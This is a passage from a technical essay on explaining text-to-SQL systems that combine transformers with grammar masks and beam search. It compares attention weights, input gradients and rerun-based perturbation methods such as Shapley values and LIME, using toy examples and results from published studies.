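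Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. This worked, though the weights could not move as far as in Jain and Wallace's search. On film reviews, the new network matched the original's accuracy, and its weights differed from the original ones by 0.405 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. Finally, they used various sets of weights to guide a much simpler network that sees each word in isolation. Its F1 scores were:

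| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best guide on three of the four tasks and nearly tied for best on the other, so they contain information about which words help with the task. However, Wiegreffe and Pinter describe this as a kind of word importance that doesn't depend on the model. The result doesn't show that the original network relied on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that their results should make researchers cautious about faithfulness.

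Later papers found problems with these designs too. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that a network trained to copy another's predictions must also copy its mistakes, which pushes it towards similar attention weights. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) extended the method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method failed to produce different weights. So alternative weights may be easy to find mainly when the output is a simple label. Jain and Wallace left out tasks that generate sequences, so their experiments offer little direct evidence about text-to-SQL.

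Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, uses a less demanding test of whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer, regardless of any earlier mixing. When Serrano removed the sentence with the highest weight from a text classifier's attention layer and rescaled the other weights, the predicted class changed in only 9% to 14% of cases, depending on the dataset. One reason may be that several sentences often point to the same class. But removing items in the order of a gradient-based ranking usually changed the class sooner than removing them in order of attention, so the attention ranking was not the best available even on this less demanding test.

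In slides from January 2025, Lopardo and colleagues still write that "the debate is not settled". Their own contribution is mathematical. For a simplified transformer with one layer, they derive an approximate formula for the score that LIME, the perturbation method that fits a linear model, would give to word j:

βⱼ ≈ (3/2) · Σ W(αₜvₜ − α′ₜv′ₜ)

The sum runs over the positions t where the word occurs. W is the output layer, αₜ and vₜ are the attention weight and value vector, and the primed symbols are the same quantities for a blank token in that position. A word gets a high score if its weighted value vector, after passing through the output layer, differs a lot from that of a blank. The attention weight alone leaves out both the value vector and the output layer.

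The same slides give an example from other researchers, in which a one-layer transformer can learn two very different ways to count how often each letter occurs in a sequence. In one, the attention weights pick out matching letters. In the other, they are nearly the same for every letter except the one being counted, so an analyst who had only those weights would learn almost nothing about how the model counts.

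Few researchers now seem to defend raw attention weights as faithful explanations. Huang and Chan, for example, use the raw weights from the last layer as a baseline for other methods to beat. More recent work tries to correct the weights.

### Repairing attention scores

Value-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by the length of its value vector. This corrects the mismatch between a position's weight and the size of its contribution to the head's output. It also lowers the scores of most attention sinks, which are positions that receive large weights regardless of their relevance. Contribution weights also account for the vector's direction. Both methods describe one layer at a time, so they don't trace the information that earlier layers mixed into a position back to the input words.

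Attention rollout addresses the mixing. It averages the heads in each layer, usually adds a fixed share for the residual connection, multiplies the weights along each path from an input word to the position of interest, and sums the results. Suppose `age` has first-layer weights of 0.6 on "older" and 0.4 on itself, while "older" has a weight of 1 on itself. In the second layer, the final position has weights of 0.9 on `age` and 0.1 on "older". The second layer alone would give "older" a score of 0.1. Rollout, leaving out the residual share, gives it 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64.

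Rollout gives a better account of how "older" could have reached the output, but it still ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward steps. An attention sink keeps its inflated share through every multiplication. Rollout also assumes that the residual connection has the same share for every word, whatever the network does with it.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues address the differences between heads. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient for every head from experiments in which the model cannot see parts of its input. The score of an input token s is

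score(s) = Σₕ θₕ · Aₕ(s)

where Aₕ(s) is the attention weight that head h puts on s, averaged over the generated tokens, and θₕ is the head's coefficient. For each of 2,000 training examples, they hid a random half or so of the tokens 32 times and recorded how probable the original answer remained. They then fitted the coefficients so that the scores predicted these probabilities. This costs about as much as 64,000 runs of the model. Afterwards, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run.

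AT2 consistently outperformed both average attention and a gradient method on the three models tested. It roughly matched a method that hides parts of the input afresh for every answer, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention was quite inaccurate. These results are evidence that attention weights can be useful for attribution. The weights contain a signal about what influences the model, but researchers have to run experiments to find out which heads carry it.

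AT2's coefficients predict the transformer's probability of an answer, so to use them on a hybrid system, an analyst would have to fit them to reruns of the whole system instead. The choice of training examples also matters. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that reasons about images, using up to 1,152 attention features for each pair of image region and generated passage. It takes its training features only from examples that the model answered correctly. Coefficients learned that way for text-to-SQL might not work for incorrect queries, which are the ones Ning and colleagues wanted to explain.

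### The same weights with the mask on and off

All the problems so far would also arise in a transformer working alone, so Ning and colleagues would have had good reason to avoid raw attention weights even if SmBoP had no rules or search. But their argument is about the components outside the transformer, and for a grammar mask it takes a few steps to prove.

At each decoding step, the transformer computes its attention weights A(x, p) and then its logits z(x, p) from the input x and the output so far, called the prefix p. The system adds the mask m to the logits only after that. The mask is 0 for permitted tokens and minus infinity for forbidden ones, and greedy decoding picks the token with the highest value of z + m. Switching the mask off changes m but not x, p, A or z.

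In the earlier three-token example, a mask that forbids *a* changes the output from *a* to *b*. The attention weights are the same with and without the mask, so any score computed only from them is also the same. Such a score therefore cannot explain why the system produced *b* instead of *a*.

The repairs do not help with this. Value vectors and rollout results are the same with the mask on or off. Coefficients learned from reruns of the whole system could reflect the mask's average effect, but once fixed, they would still give the same scores for a given question and prefix with the mask on or off.

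PICARD, for example, filters T5's candidates without modifying T5. When T5-Large wrote `cell_phone` instead of `cell_number`, running PICARD would not have changed its attention weights up to the point where the two names diverge.

The proof requires both runs to have the same prefix. Once the mask changes a token, the prefixes differ, and so do the attention weights at every later step. An analyst who compares two complete runs will therefore find different weights, but this difference results from the mask's effect and doesn't explain it. In SmBoP, the encoder runs once before the type rule applies, so the attention weights in all 32 encoder layers stay the same for the whole run. The decoder's attention weights can change as soon as the rule changes which trees are in the beam.

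The argument also applies only to components that act after the transformer has computed its weights. SmBoP's string matches, and the error messages that some systems feed back to the model, come earlier and can change the weights.

The weights may still help explain the output. If the mask forbids a, the transformer's scores for b and c still determine the choice between them, and the weights may show which words the transformer used to score them. An analyst could report the weights together with a list of what the mask removed, which would cover more of the system than either does alone.

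In left-to-right models, all candidates for the next token share one set of attention weights. The model uses those weights to build a single vector and computes every logit from it, so the weights cannot show why b scored higher than c, with or without a mask. SmBoP is easier to examine in this respect because each tree in its beam has its own attention weights over the question, and one could look up the weights for `age ≥ 60` separately.

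### Evidence from text-to-SQL

In *On Linearizing Structured Data in Encoder-Decoder Language Models*, Shao and Nakashole (2024) studied how much information attention weights contain in text-to-SQL. They used T5-large, a plain transformer with 24 encoder and 24 decoder layers, adapted to the Spider dataset. The model reads the question and the schema as one sequence of text. They left out PICARD and similar filters to understand the transformer itself.

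The encoder's attention differed clearly between columns that belong in the correct query and columns that don't. In one head of the last layer, relevant columns put 73% of their attention on the question, and irrelevant ones only 6%. In two other heads, irrelevant columns put more than 40% of their attention on one of the extra vectors learned when the model was adapted to the task, while relevant columns put about 1% there.

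Shao and Nakashole then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from such weights whether a column is relevant. They compared it with the columns that the full model used in its queries and with a rule that picks columns whose names appear in the question:

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on attention weights | 97.3% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 0.860 |
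| Full model | 98.4% | 93.2% | 89.9% | 0.915 |
| Name matching | 94.0% | 86.2% | 46.3% | 0.603 |

Precision is the share of selected columns that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant columns that are selected. Accuracy is misleadingly high here because fewer than 10% of the columns are relevant, so a method that selected none would score above 90%. By F1, the classifier came fairly close to the full model and did far better than name matching. So whatever their weaknesses, the attention weights in this model's encoder contain most of the information needed to choose columns.

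This doesn't make them a faithful attribution. The classifier predicts which columns the correct query contains, while an attribution should explain the query the system produced, even when that query is wrong. Some of the classifier's most informative features may be weights on the learned extra vectors, which aren't words in the question. A weight can also predict relevance without affecting the output. If earlier layers have already marked `age` as relevant in its vector, that mark could produce both the attention pattern in the last layer and the choice of `age` in the query. Changing the pattern might then not change the query.

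Finding out requires an intervention. Shao and Nakashole blocked the schema's attention to the question in the encoder, the decoder's attention to the question, or both, and measured how well the model still predicted column names. They blocked attention either by setting the unwanted weights to zero or by removing them before the softmax, which makes the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one.

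| Blocked attention | Column score, weights set to zero | Column score, removed before softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Schema to question, in the encoder | 0.907 | 0.688 |
| Decoder to question | 0.906 | 0.913 |
| Both | 0.641 | 0.299 |

Blocking either route alone by setting its attention weights to zero did little damage, but blocking both did a lot. The question's content can evidently reach the columns by either route, and each can largely make up for the loss of the other. High attention on one route therefore doesn't show that the output depended on it. The large gap between 0.907 and 0.688 also shows that the result depends on the method of blocking.

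The damage was greater for complete queries, where one mistake can make the result wrong. Normally 68.1% of the model's queries returned the right result. Blocking the encoder route in all layers lowered this to 53.9% with the first method and 23.7% with the second. Blocking it only in the lower half of the encoder lowered it just to 66.5%, even with the second method. So the model uses the encoder's attention to the question, mostly in the upper layers.

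These experiments blocked whole routes and ranges of layers without isolating the particular heads that the classifier found informative. Those heads might influence the choice of columns or merely reflect it. The classifier's features also treat the question as a single block, so even a perfect prediction that `age` is relevant would not show whether "older" or "60" led to its use in the query.

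## What input gradients measure and what they miss

Unlike an attention weight, an input gradient depends on everything that happens between a word and the chosen score, including the value vectors, residual connections and feed-forward steps.

Gradients also cover more of a hybrid system than Ning and colleagues suggest. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes them, works through any chain of smooth computations, whether or not they belong to a transformer. In SmBoP, such a chain connects the question words to the score of the returned tree, so a gradient of that score also covers the small networks that score the trees. It leaves out steps that are not smooth, such as cutting the beam to 30 trees or looking up a string match. The gradient can also mislead an analyst who differentiates a score the system did not use.

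### From a gradient to a score for each word

Let S be the chosen score and eᵢ the embedding of word i. Researchers commonly reduce the gradient ∂S/∂eᵢ to one number in one of these ways:

- Plain saliency: ‖∂S/∂eᵢ‖
- Input-times-gradient: eᵢ · ∂S/∂eᵢ
- Integrated gradients: (eᵢ − eᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂eᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at the point e′ + α(e − e′)

Plain saliency is the length of the gradient. It shows how strongly S would respond to a tiny change in the word's embedding in the most effective direction, but not whether the word raises or lowers S. Marasović cautions in *A Quick Tour of NLP Explainability* that a small change to a token's embedding does not necessarily mean anything. For example, there may be no English word whose embedding is that close to the embedding of "older".

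Input-times-gradient is a signed estimate of how much S would drop if the word's embedding were reduced to zero, assuming the slope stayed at its current value. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the method assumes an infinitesimal change, but removing a word is a large one.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with functions that flatten out. The method requires a baseline e′, an input that represents the absence of information, such as all-zero embeddings. The analyst computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies the average gradient by the input's distance from the baseline.

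Their example is f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so plain saliency and input-times-gradient both give x a score of zero. This is an extreme case of saturation, the problem shown earlier with the curve 1 − e^(−5x). With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients averages a slope of 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. It multiplies that average, 0.5, by the distance of 2, which gives x a score of 1.

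Integrated gradients also satisfy completeness, which means the scores of all inputs add up to S(e) − S(e′). Completeness doesn't determine how to divide that total among the inputs. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), x₁ is the smaller number along the whole path and gets all the credit. Shapley values would give each input half, since neither can raise the minimum alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer to the other "somewhat subjective". A condition such as `age ≥ 60` raises the same difficulty, because it needs both a column and a value.

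### Which score to differentiate

For a classifier, Marasović lists the probability of the top prediction, its logit and the loss as scores that could be differentiated. The choice of score affects the explanation, even for a single run. When *Jacobian Scopes* applied a gradient method to a Llama 3.2 model, the logit for "liberal" depended most on the word "Columbia" and the logit for "conservative" on "the South". Both results can be right because they explain different scores.

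In a hybrid system, the analyst also has to choose between scores from before and after the rules. The three-token example can show the difference if its logits depend on two words:

z_a = 3x₁, z_b = 2x₂, z_c = 1

x₁ and x₂ stand for the embeddings of word 1 and word 2, and both equal 1, so the logits are 3, 2 and 1 as before. The mask forbids a, so greedy decoding outputs b. Word 1 has no influence on this result, because b has a higher logit than c whenever 2x₂ is greater than 1, regardless of x₁.

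Suppose the analyst nevertheless differentiates the ordinary log-probability of b, which is z_b − log(exp(z_a) + exp(z_b) + exp(z_c)). The derivatives are

∂ log p_b / ∂x₁ = −3p_a = −3 × 0.665 = −2.00

∂ log p_b / ∂x₂ = 2(1 − p_b) = 2 × 0.755 = 1.51

Word 1 looks like the most important word. It raises the logit of a, which takes probability away from b, but the mask has already ruled a out. With the mask applied before the softmax, exp(z_a) drops out of the sum. The derivative for word 1 becomes 0 and the one for word 2 becomes 2 × (1 − 0.731) = 0.54. The table also gives integrated gradients from a baseline where both words are 0:

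| Score of b | Gradient, word 1 | Gradient, word 2 | Integrated gradients, word 1 | Integrated gradients, word 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Log-probability, no mask | −2.00 | 1.51 | −1.34 | 1.48 |
| Log-probability, a forbidden | 0 | 0.54 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Log-probability, only b permitted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated gradients do not correct a poor choice of score, since word 1 still gets −1.34 without the mask. Using the plain logit z_b as the score gives word 1 an attribution of 0, but only because z_b happens not to depend on x₁. It also gives word 2 an attribution of 2 when b is the only permitted token and neither word can affect the output.

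Differentiating through the mask fixes this. For a given prefix, the mask only removes some terms from a sum, so the masked probability is as smooth as the ordinary one. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) attributes a model's answer by adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, each computed over the full vocabulary. To adapt this score to a hybrid system, an analyst would compute each log-probability over the permitted tokens only. If the system samples from the masked probabilities, the sum is the exact log-probability that the whole system produces that output.

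The analyst should apply the mask token by token, as the system does. Alpay and Senturk prove that dividing the model's probability for the whole query by the total probability of all legal queries can give a different distribution. In their example, a system with a mask starts its output with the token b 40% of the time, but only 6.25% of the legal outputs that the unmasked model would produce start with b. A gradient of the whole-query ratio would therefore explain a different system from the one in use.

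The right score also depends on how the system ranks its candidates. PICARD's beam search, for example, adds up T5's log-probabilities without rescaling them. If b competes with an unfinished query with a different prefix, a higher x₁ lowers b's total and can push it out of the beam, so −2.00 is the correct derivative for word 1 in that comparison.

Analysts often want to know why the system chose one output over another. According to social science research cited by Marasović, explanations usually answer questions of this form. For b against c, the natural score is z_b − z_c, whose gradient is (0, 2) with or without the mask, since a mask preserves the relative probabilities of permitted tokens. For b against a, the gradient of z_b − z_a is (−3, 2), but it does not explain the output. The transformer scored a higher than b, and the system chose b because the grammar forbade a.

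Some newer methods explain the whole next-token distribution instead of one token. Fisher Scope, from *Jacobian Scopes*, finds the direction in the model's last layer along which a small change would alter the distribution most. It does so with the matrix

F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

where W converts the last layer's vector into logits and p is the vector of token probabilities. In a hybrid system, part of p may belong to forbidden tokens, and the analyst can replace p with the masked probabilities. If only one token is permitted, the whole matrix becomes zero, as it should.

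In SmBoP, an analyst can easily avoid differentiating the wrong score. Training already uses a softmax over candidate trees with the type rule applied, so the gradients of those log-probabilities take the rule into account. The type rule is therefore a weak reason to reject gradients in the system that Ning and colleagues studied, and the beam is a better one.

### When the search discards a candidate

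Suppose a beam keeps only one candidate. Candidate A scores 1 + x, where x is the contribution of some word, and candidate B scores 1.9. With x = 1, A wins by 2 to 1.9, and the system builds the final query from A. The final tree scores 4 if the system builds on A and 3 if it builds on B, so x affects that score only by determining which candidate wins.

The gradient of the final score with respect to x is zero. Yet if x falls to 0.8, A scores 1.8, and the system keeps B and returns a different query. Differentiating through the selection does not help, because the final score is a step function of x. The score is 3 when x < 0.9 and 4 when x > 0.9, so its slope is zero on both sides of the step and undefined at the step.

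In SmBoP, the gradient would rarely be exactly zero, because the vectors of the surviving trees carry information from the question into later scores. But it only measures how a word affects the final tree's score when the surviving trees stay the same, not how the word affects which trees survive. SmBoP cuts its candidates once for the starting beam and again at each of nine steps.

Integrated gradients normally guarantee completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the change in the output, but that guarantee fails here. On the path from x = 0 to x = 1, the gradient is zero wherever it exists, so x gets an attribution of 0 even though the final score rises from 3 to 4. Sundararajan and colleagues state completeness for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, which would include this one, but a footnote adds that the function must be continuous. A gap between the total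 attribution and the change in output is a sign that the path may have crossed a jump. The absence of a gap doesn't rule out jumps, because jumps in opposite directions can cancel out.

Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, extended the method to functions with jumps. They worked on credit scoring, where lenders combine neural networks with decision trees. A tree's output jumps when an input crosses a threshold. Their method computes ordinary integrated gradients on the smooth stretches of the path and adds credit for each jump. When a jump depends on a single input, that input gets the whole change in value (see also *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, 2020). In the example, x would get the missing 1.

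Merrill and colleagues prove that theirs is the only method that satisfies a certain set of axioms, but the proof covers only jumps where individual inputs cross fixed thresholds. Beam search drops a tree when another tree's learned score overtakes its own, and both scores can depend on every number in every embedding. In that case, different smooth approximations of the same jump can divide the credit among the inputs differently.

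Merrill and colleagues suggest assigning the credit at right angles to the boundary. Suppose A scores 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂, B scores 1.9, and both words go from 0 to 1. Word 1 would get a quarter of the jump and word 2 three quarters, matching their shares of A's score. This split seems reasonable, but the proof does not cover it. The analyst would also have to find every point on the path where any of thousands of candidate trees enters or leaves the beam in a way that affects the final score.

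A simpler approach is to differentiate the margin by which a candidate survived. In the beam-of-one example, the margin is (1 + x) − 1.9, which is 0.1 at x = 1 and has a slope of 1. So the word mattered, and lowering x by more than 0.1 would change the survivor. In SmBoP, the margin would be the difference between a tree's score and the score of the best discarded tree. This margin also captures the effect of words that could push a tree out of the beam by raising its competitors' scores. But the analyst has to know which cuts affected the returned query, because many trees in the beam never become part of it.

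### Words that act through fixed rules

In SmBoP, the string match between "actors" and the table `actor` adds a relation vector to the attention formula. The gradient with respect to the embedding of "actors" treats this vector as a constant, so it leaves out the effect of the match.

Let S = x + m, where x is what a word contributes through its embedding and m is 2 if the word matches a name in the schema and 0 otherwise. If x = 1 and the word matches, S is 3. The gradient with respect to x is 1 whether or not the word matches, and input-times-gradient also gives the word a score of 1. Neither score includes the 2 that the word contributed through its spelling. If the user had written "performers" instead, with the same x but no match, S would have been only 1.

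The omission could be large in practice, given how much accuracy RAT-SQL lost without the relations between question and schema.

An analyst can recover part of this route, because the relation vector is a list of numbers inside the network and S has a gradient with respect to it. The analyst could compute integrated gradients from the "no match" vector to the "match" vector and add the result to the score of the word that caused the match. In the example, this would give the word the missing 2. The analyst would need to know the matching program in detail and decide how to divide the credit when a match involves several words.

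Values that SmBoP copies from the question, such as "60", cause a similar problem. If the user asks about actors older than 70 instead, the query will contain 70, but the tree's score may hardly change because both numbers are plausible ages. The gradient for "60" could be tiny even though the query copies its value from it. This matters for research on errors because many of SmBoP's wrong queries contain wrong values.

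### Making the search smooth

Another way to deal with the beam is to replace the hard cut with a soft one. In a soft version of top-K selection, every candidate stays in the beam with a weight between 0 and 1. For a beam of one with two candidates, A's weight could be

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)/τ))

where s_A and s_B are the two scores and τ, the temperature, sets how gradual the transition is. The final score becomes 4w + 3(1 − w), a smooth function of x. With x = 1 and a baseline of 0, the results depend heavily on τ:

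| Temperature τ | Weight of A | Gradient for x | Integrated gradients for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 1.97 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.005 | 1.00 |

The plain gradient varies by a factor of more than 400 depending on the temperature τ, so its size reflects the analyst's choice of τ as much as the word's importance. At a low temperature, the soft system behaves almost exactly like the real one, but the gradient is close to zero again. At a high temperature, the gradient describes a blend of A and B that the real system never builds. In SmBoP, the decoder would receive vectors that mix two trees, a kind of input it was never trained on.

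Integrated gradients recover the full jump of 1 at a low temperature, but almost all of the rise occurs on a short stretch of the path around x = 0.9, so an analyst who uses too few points can miss or exaggerate it. With 20 evenly spaced points and τ = 0.01, the estimate is 0.71 if 0.9 falls midway between two points and 1.32 if it falls exactly on one.

One can instead keep the hard choices and make them random. Let the system draw an output y with probability q(y|x), and let R(y) be any output measure, such as 1 if the query uses the column `age` and 0 if it does not. The score-function estimator, which is known in reinforcement learning as REINFORCE, uses the identity

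∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y) · ∇ log q(y|x)]

where E is the average over sampled outputs. R does not have to be smooth, so it could even depend on the result of running the query. In the three-token example with a forbidden, let R be 1 for b and 0 for c. The system outputs b 73.1% of the time, each time contributing a gradient of (0, 0.54), so the average is (0, 0.39). This is exactly the gradient of b's masked probability.

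The estimator suits systems that already sample their output, as chatbots often do. SmBoP always keeps the highest-scoring trees, so an analyst would have to build a random version of it and explain that version's average behaviour. The estimates are also noisy, particularly when R is rarely 1, and each sample requires a run of the system and a backward pass, so the method may take as much computation as perturbing the words. The estimator also keeps the string matches and copied text fixed, as soft selection does.

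### Weaknesses within the transformer

Even with these repairs, a hybrid system's gradients would still have the problems that gradients have in ordinary transformers. One of them is saturation, which also occurs in the softmax. If x₂ in the three-token example were 5 instead of 1, the masked probability of b would be about 0.9999 and the gradient for word 2 only about 0.0002, although word 2 is the only reason b is more probable than c. When the grammar permits only b, the gradient is exactly zero because word 2 then has no effect. Integrated gradients can distinguish the two cases, giving word 2 a score of about 1.31 when c is permitted and 0 when it is not.

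They require a baseline, however, and language models often lack a good one. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes list zero embeddings, padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as options, and warn that the choice can change the scores dramatically. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token for a model trained to predict masked tokens, which has therefore learned to treat a mask as missing information. Models trained to write from left to right have no such token and never learned to treat zero embeddings or padding as missing information, so their behaviour near the baseline may have little to do with the output being explained.

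The points between the baseline and the real input usually do not correspond to words either. Bau Lab's notes describe a 2024 variant, uniform discretized integrated gradients, that follows a curved path closer to real word embeddings and performed better on sentiment analysis and question answering.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) cites a 2019 result by Kindermans and colleagues that adding a constant to the input can change some saliency methods' scores while the network's output stays the same. Input-times-gradient is one such method. Suppose a network computes 2x, with x = 1. If someone adds 10 to every input and adjusts the network to subtract 10 again, the output and the gradient are both still 2, but input-times-gradient rises from 2 to 22. Integrated gradients avoid this problem only if the analyst also shifts the baseline by 10.

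Researchers have also tried to test whether attribution scores reflect what a model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, or in a single layer. If the scores stay much the same, they cannot depend on what the network learned. According to Bau Lab's notes, plain gradients and integrated gradients passed, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed.

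*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that sanity-check results depend on the data. Its experiments used images containing several objects, with one model trained to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and passed the checks. Sarpong and Commey regard the checks as necessary but not sufficient.

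An analyst could apply the same idea to hybrid systems by replacing the grammar instead of the weights. For a fixed prefix and output, the gradient of the unmasked log-probability is the same under any grammar, so it would fail this check. The gradient of the masked log-probability can change with the grammar, as it does in the three-token example.

Recent experiments on language models show that gradients contain useful information but disagree on which version to use. *Jacobian Scopes* tested six models on LAMBADA, a benchmark in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. It replaced the 5%, 10% or 20% of tokens with the highest attribution scores with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. More negative results indicate a better ranking:

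| Model | Random scores | Integrated gradients | Input-times-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.26 | −1.19 | −1.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.23 | −0.69 | −1.12 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.35 | −1.71 | −1.72 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.42 | −0.69 | −1.56 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.29 | −1.50 | −1.70 |

On LAMBADA, integrated gradients and input-times-gradient both clearly beat random scores on every model, but integrated gradients never did better than input-times-gradient, which takes much less compute. On a translation benchmark, integrated gradients had the best result of all the methods for Gemma 3 4B. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to find tokens for steering a model's behaviour, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it compared. The LAMBADA test may also favour input-times-gradient, because the test sets embeddings to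 zero and input-times-gradient approximates the effect of that exact change.

Huang and Chan obtained weaker results with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five datasets. They removed words at random, with probabilities based on the attribution scores, and kept the expected number of removed words the same for every method. When the highest-scoring words were most likely to stay, all three gradient methods preserved the models' predictions better than random scores did. When those words were most likely to be removed, the gradient methods did no more damage to Mistral's predictions than random scores did. On average, input-times-gradient scored 0.493, plain saliency 0.490 and integrated gradients 0.499, against 0.499 for random scores (higher is better).

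## Scoring inputs by changing them and rerunning the whole system

An analyst can use perturbation without following a signal through the system. If the analyst deletes "60" from the actors question and reruns SmBoP, the new output reflects the missing value, the missing string match and any change in the beam, all of which a gradient leaves out. However, the scores depend on what the analyst counts as part of the system, how they change a word and how they compare two outputs.

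### The procedure

1. Fix the system's boundary and settings, including the schema, the database contents, the beam size and any random seed.
2. Divide the input into units, such as words, phrases or column names.
3. Choose an output measure.
4. Choose a perturbation, such as deleting a unit or replacing it.
5. Run the system on the original input and on each changed version.
6. Combine the differences in the output measure into one score per unit.

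A rerun accounts only for the components it includes. An analyst who changes the question but reruns T5 without PICARD's parser gets scores for T5 alone, which, like attention weights, leave out the parser's effect on the output. If the deployed system retries after a database error, the reruns should include the retry.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues applied this procedure to summarization and question answering in their MExGen framework. They used greedy decoding throughout. They left some parts of the input unscored, such as punctuation, prompt templates and, in question answering, the question itself, because they wanted scores only for the passage that contained the answer. In text-to-SQL, scoring only the question's words holds the schema constant, so the scores don't measure the effect of column names.

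### What a rerun covers

Let v(S) be the output measure when the question contains only the words in the set S. Computing v(S) means running the whole system, so masks, filters and beam search affect the output as they normally would. Nobody has to describe these components mathematically or even know that they exist. The toy examples from the section on gradients illustrate this:

| Word | Gradient-based score | Drop in the output measure when the word is removed |
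|---|---|---|
| Only raises the logit of a forbidden token | −2.00 | 0 |
| Keeps candidate A in the beam | 0 | 1 |
| Also matches a name in the schema | 1 | 3 |

The output measure is exact match in the first row and the final score in the other two. In all three cases, rerunning the system gives the total effect of each word. The gradient repairs described earlier can produce the same numbers, but the analyst has to know about each component first. Identifying which component produced an effect requires experiments on the components themselves, because the reruns only measure the system as a whole.

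### From reruns to scores

Suppose someone asks "Who is the oldest singer by age?" and the system returns this query:

`SELECT name FROM singer ORDER BY age DESC LIMIT 1`

Suppose also that the system returns this query whenever the question contains "singer" and at least one of "oldest" and "age", and returns something else otherwise. The output measure is 1 for this query and 0 for any other.

Leave-one-out gives word i the score v(X) − v(X without i), where X is the full set of words. Deleting "singer" changes the query, so "singer" gets 1. Deleting only "oldest" or only "age" doesn't change the query because the other word is still there, so both get 0, although the system needs at least one of them.

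Shapley values avoid this by starting from an empty question and adding the words in every possible order. In each order, one word turns the output into the original query:

| Order of adding the words | Word that completes the query |
|---|---|
| singer, oldest, age | oldest |
| singer, age, oldest | age |
| oldest, singer, age | singer |
| age, singer, oldest | singer |
| oldest, age, singer | singer |
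| age, oldest, singer | singer |

"Singer" completes the query in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. "Oldest" and "age" get 1/6 each. The other words of the question never matter here and get 0. For longer questions, it is easier to sum over subsets than over orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of words, S runs over all sets of words that exclude word i, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before i.

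Shapley values are popular because of three properties. They add up to v(X) − v(∅), the difference in value between the full question and an empty one. Two words that contribute equally to every subset get equal scores, and a word that never changes anything gets 0. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) proves that leave-one-out shares the last two properties but not the first. If a query needs both of two words, leave-one-out gives each a score of 1, for a total of 2, while Shapley values give each 1/2. The paper also points out that an empty prompt is still valid input for a language model, so v(∅) need not be zero. For example, a text-to-SQL system given an empty question still has the schema and may return some query.

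LIME fits its linear model by regression, looking for the scores w that minimize

Σ π(z) · (w · z − v(z))²

where z is a list of ones and zeros for the words that are present and absent, and π(z) usually gives more weight to subsets close to the full question. With a constant term and equal weights on all eight subsets of the three singer words, the fit gives "singer" 0.75 and the other two 0.25 each. These scores add up to 1.25 because a straight-line model cannot represent "at least one of the two" exactly.

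Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of regression to compute Shapley values. It forces the fit to be exact for the empty and the full question and gives every other subset of k words the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of subsets of that size. In the singer example, all six remaining subsets have the same weight, and the best fit is 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. With 12 words, a subset of one word or of eleven counts 252 times as much as a subset of six. An analyst who cannot run every subset can therefore concentrate on very small and very large ones.

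### Replacing a word instead of deleting it

Deleting a word can leave a broken sentence, so Ning and colleagues chose a method that fills the gap with a likely word from BERT, a masked language model trained to fill in hidden words.

Replacing a word with one suggested by BERT keeps the question fluent but can change its meaning. For "Who is the ___ singer by age?", BERT might suggest "youngest" in place of "oldest". A good system would then sort the singers in the opposite direction, so "oldest" would get a score of 1 instead of the 0 it got from deletion. Both scores are correct, because deletion tests whether the system can do without the word, while replacement tests whether it responds to a different word in the same place.

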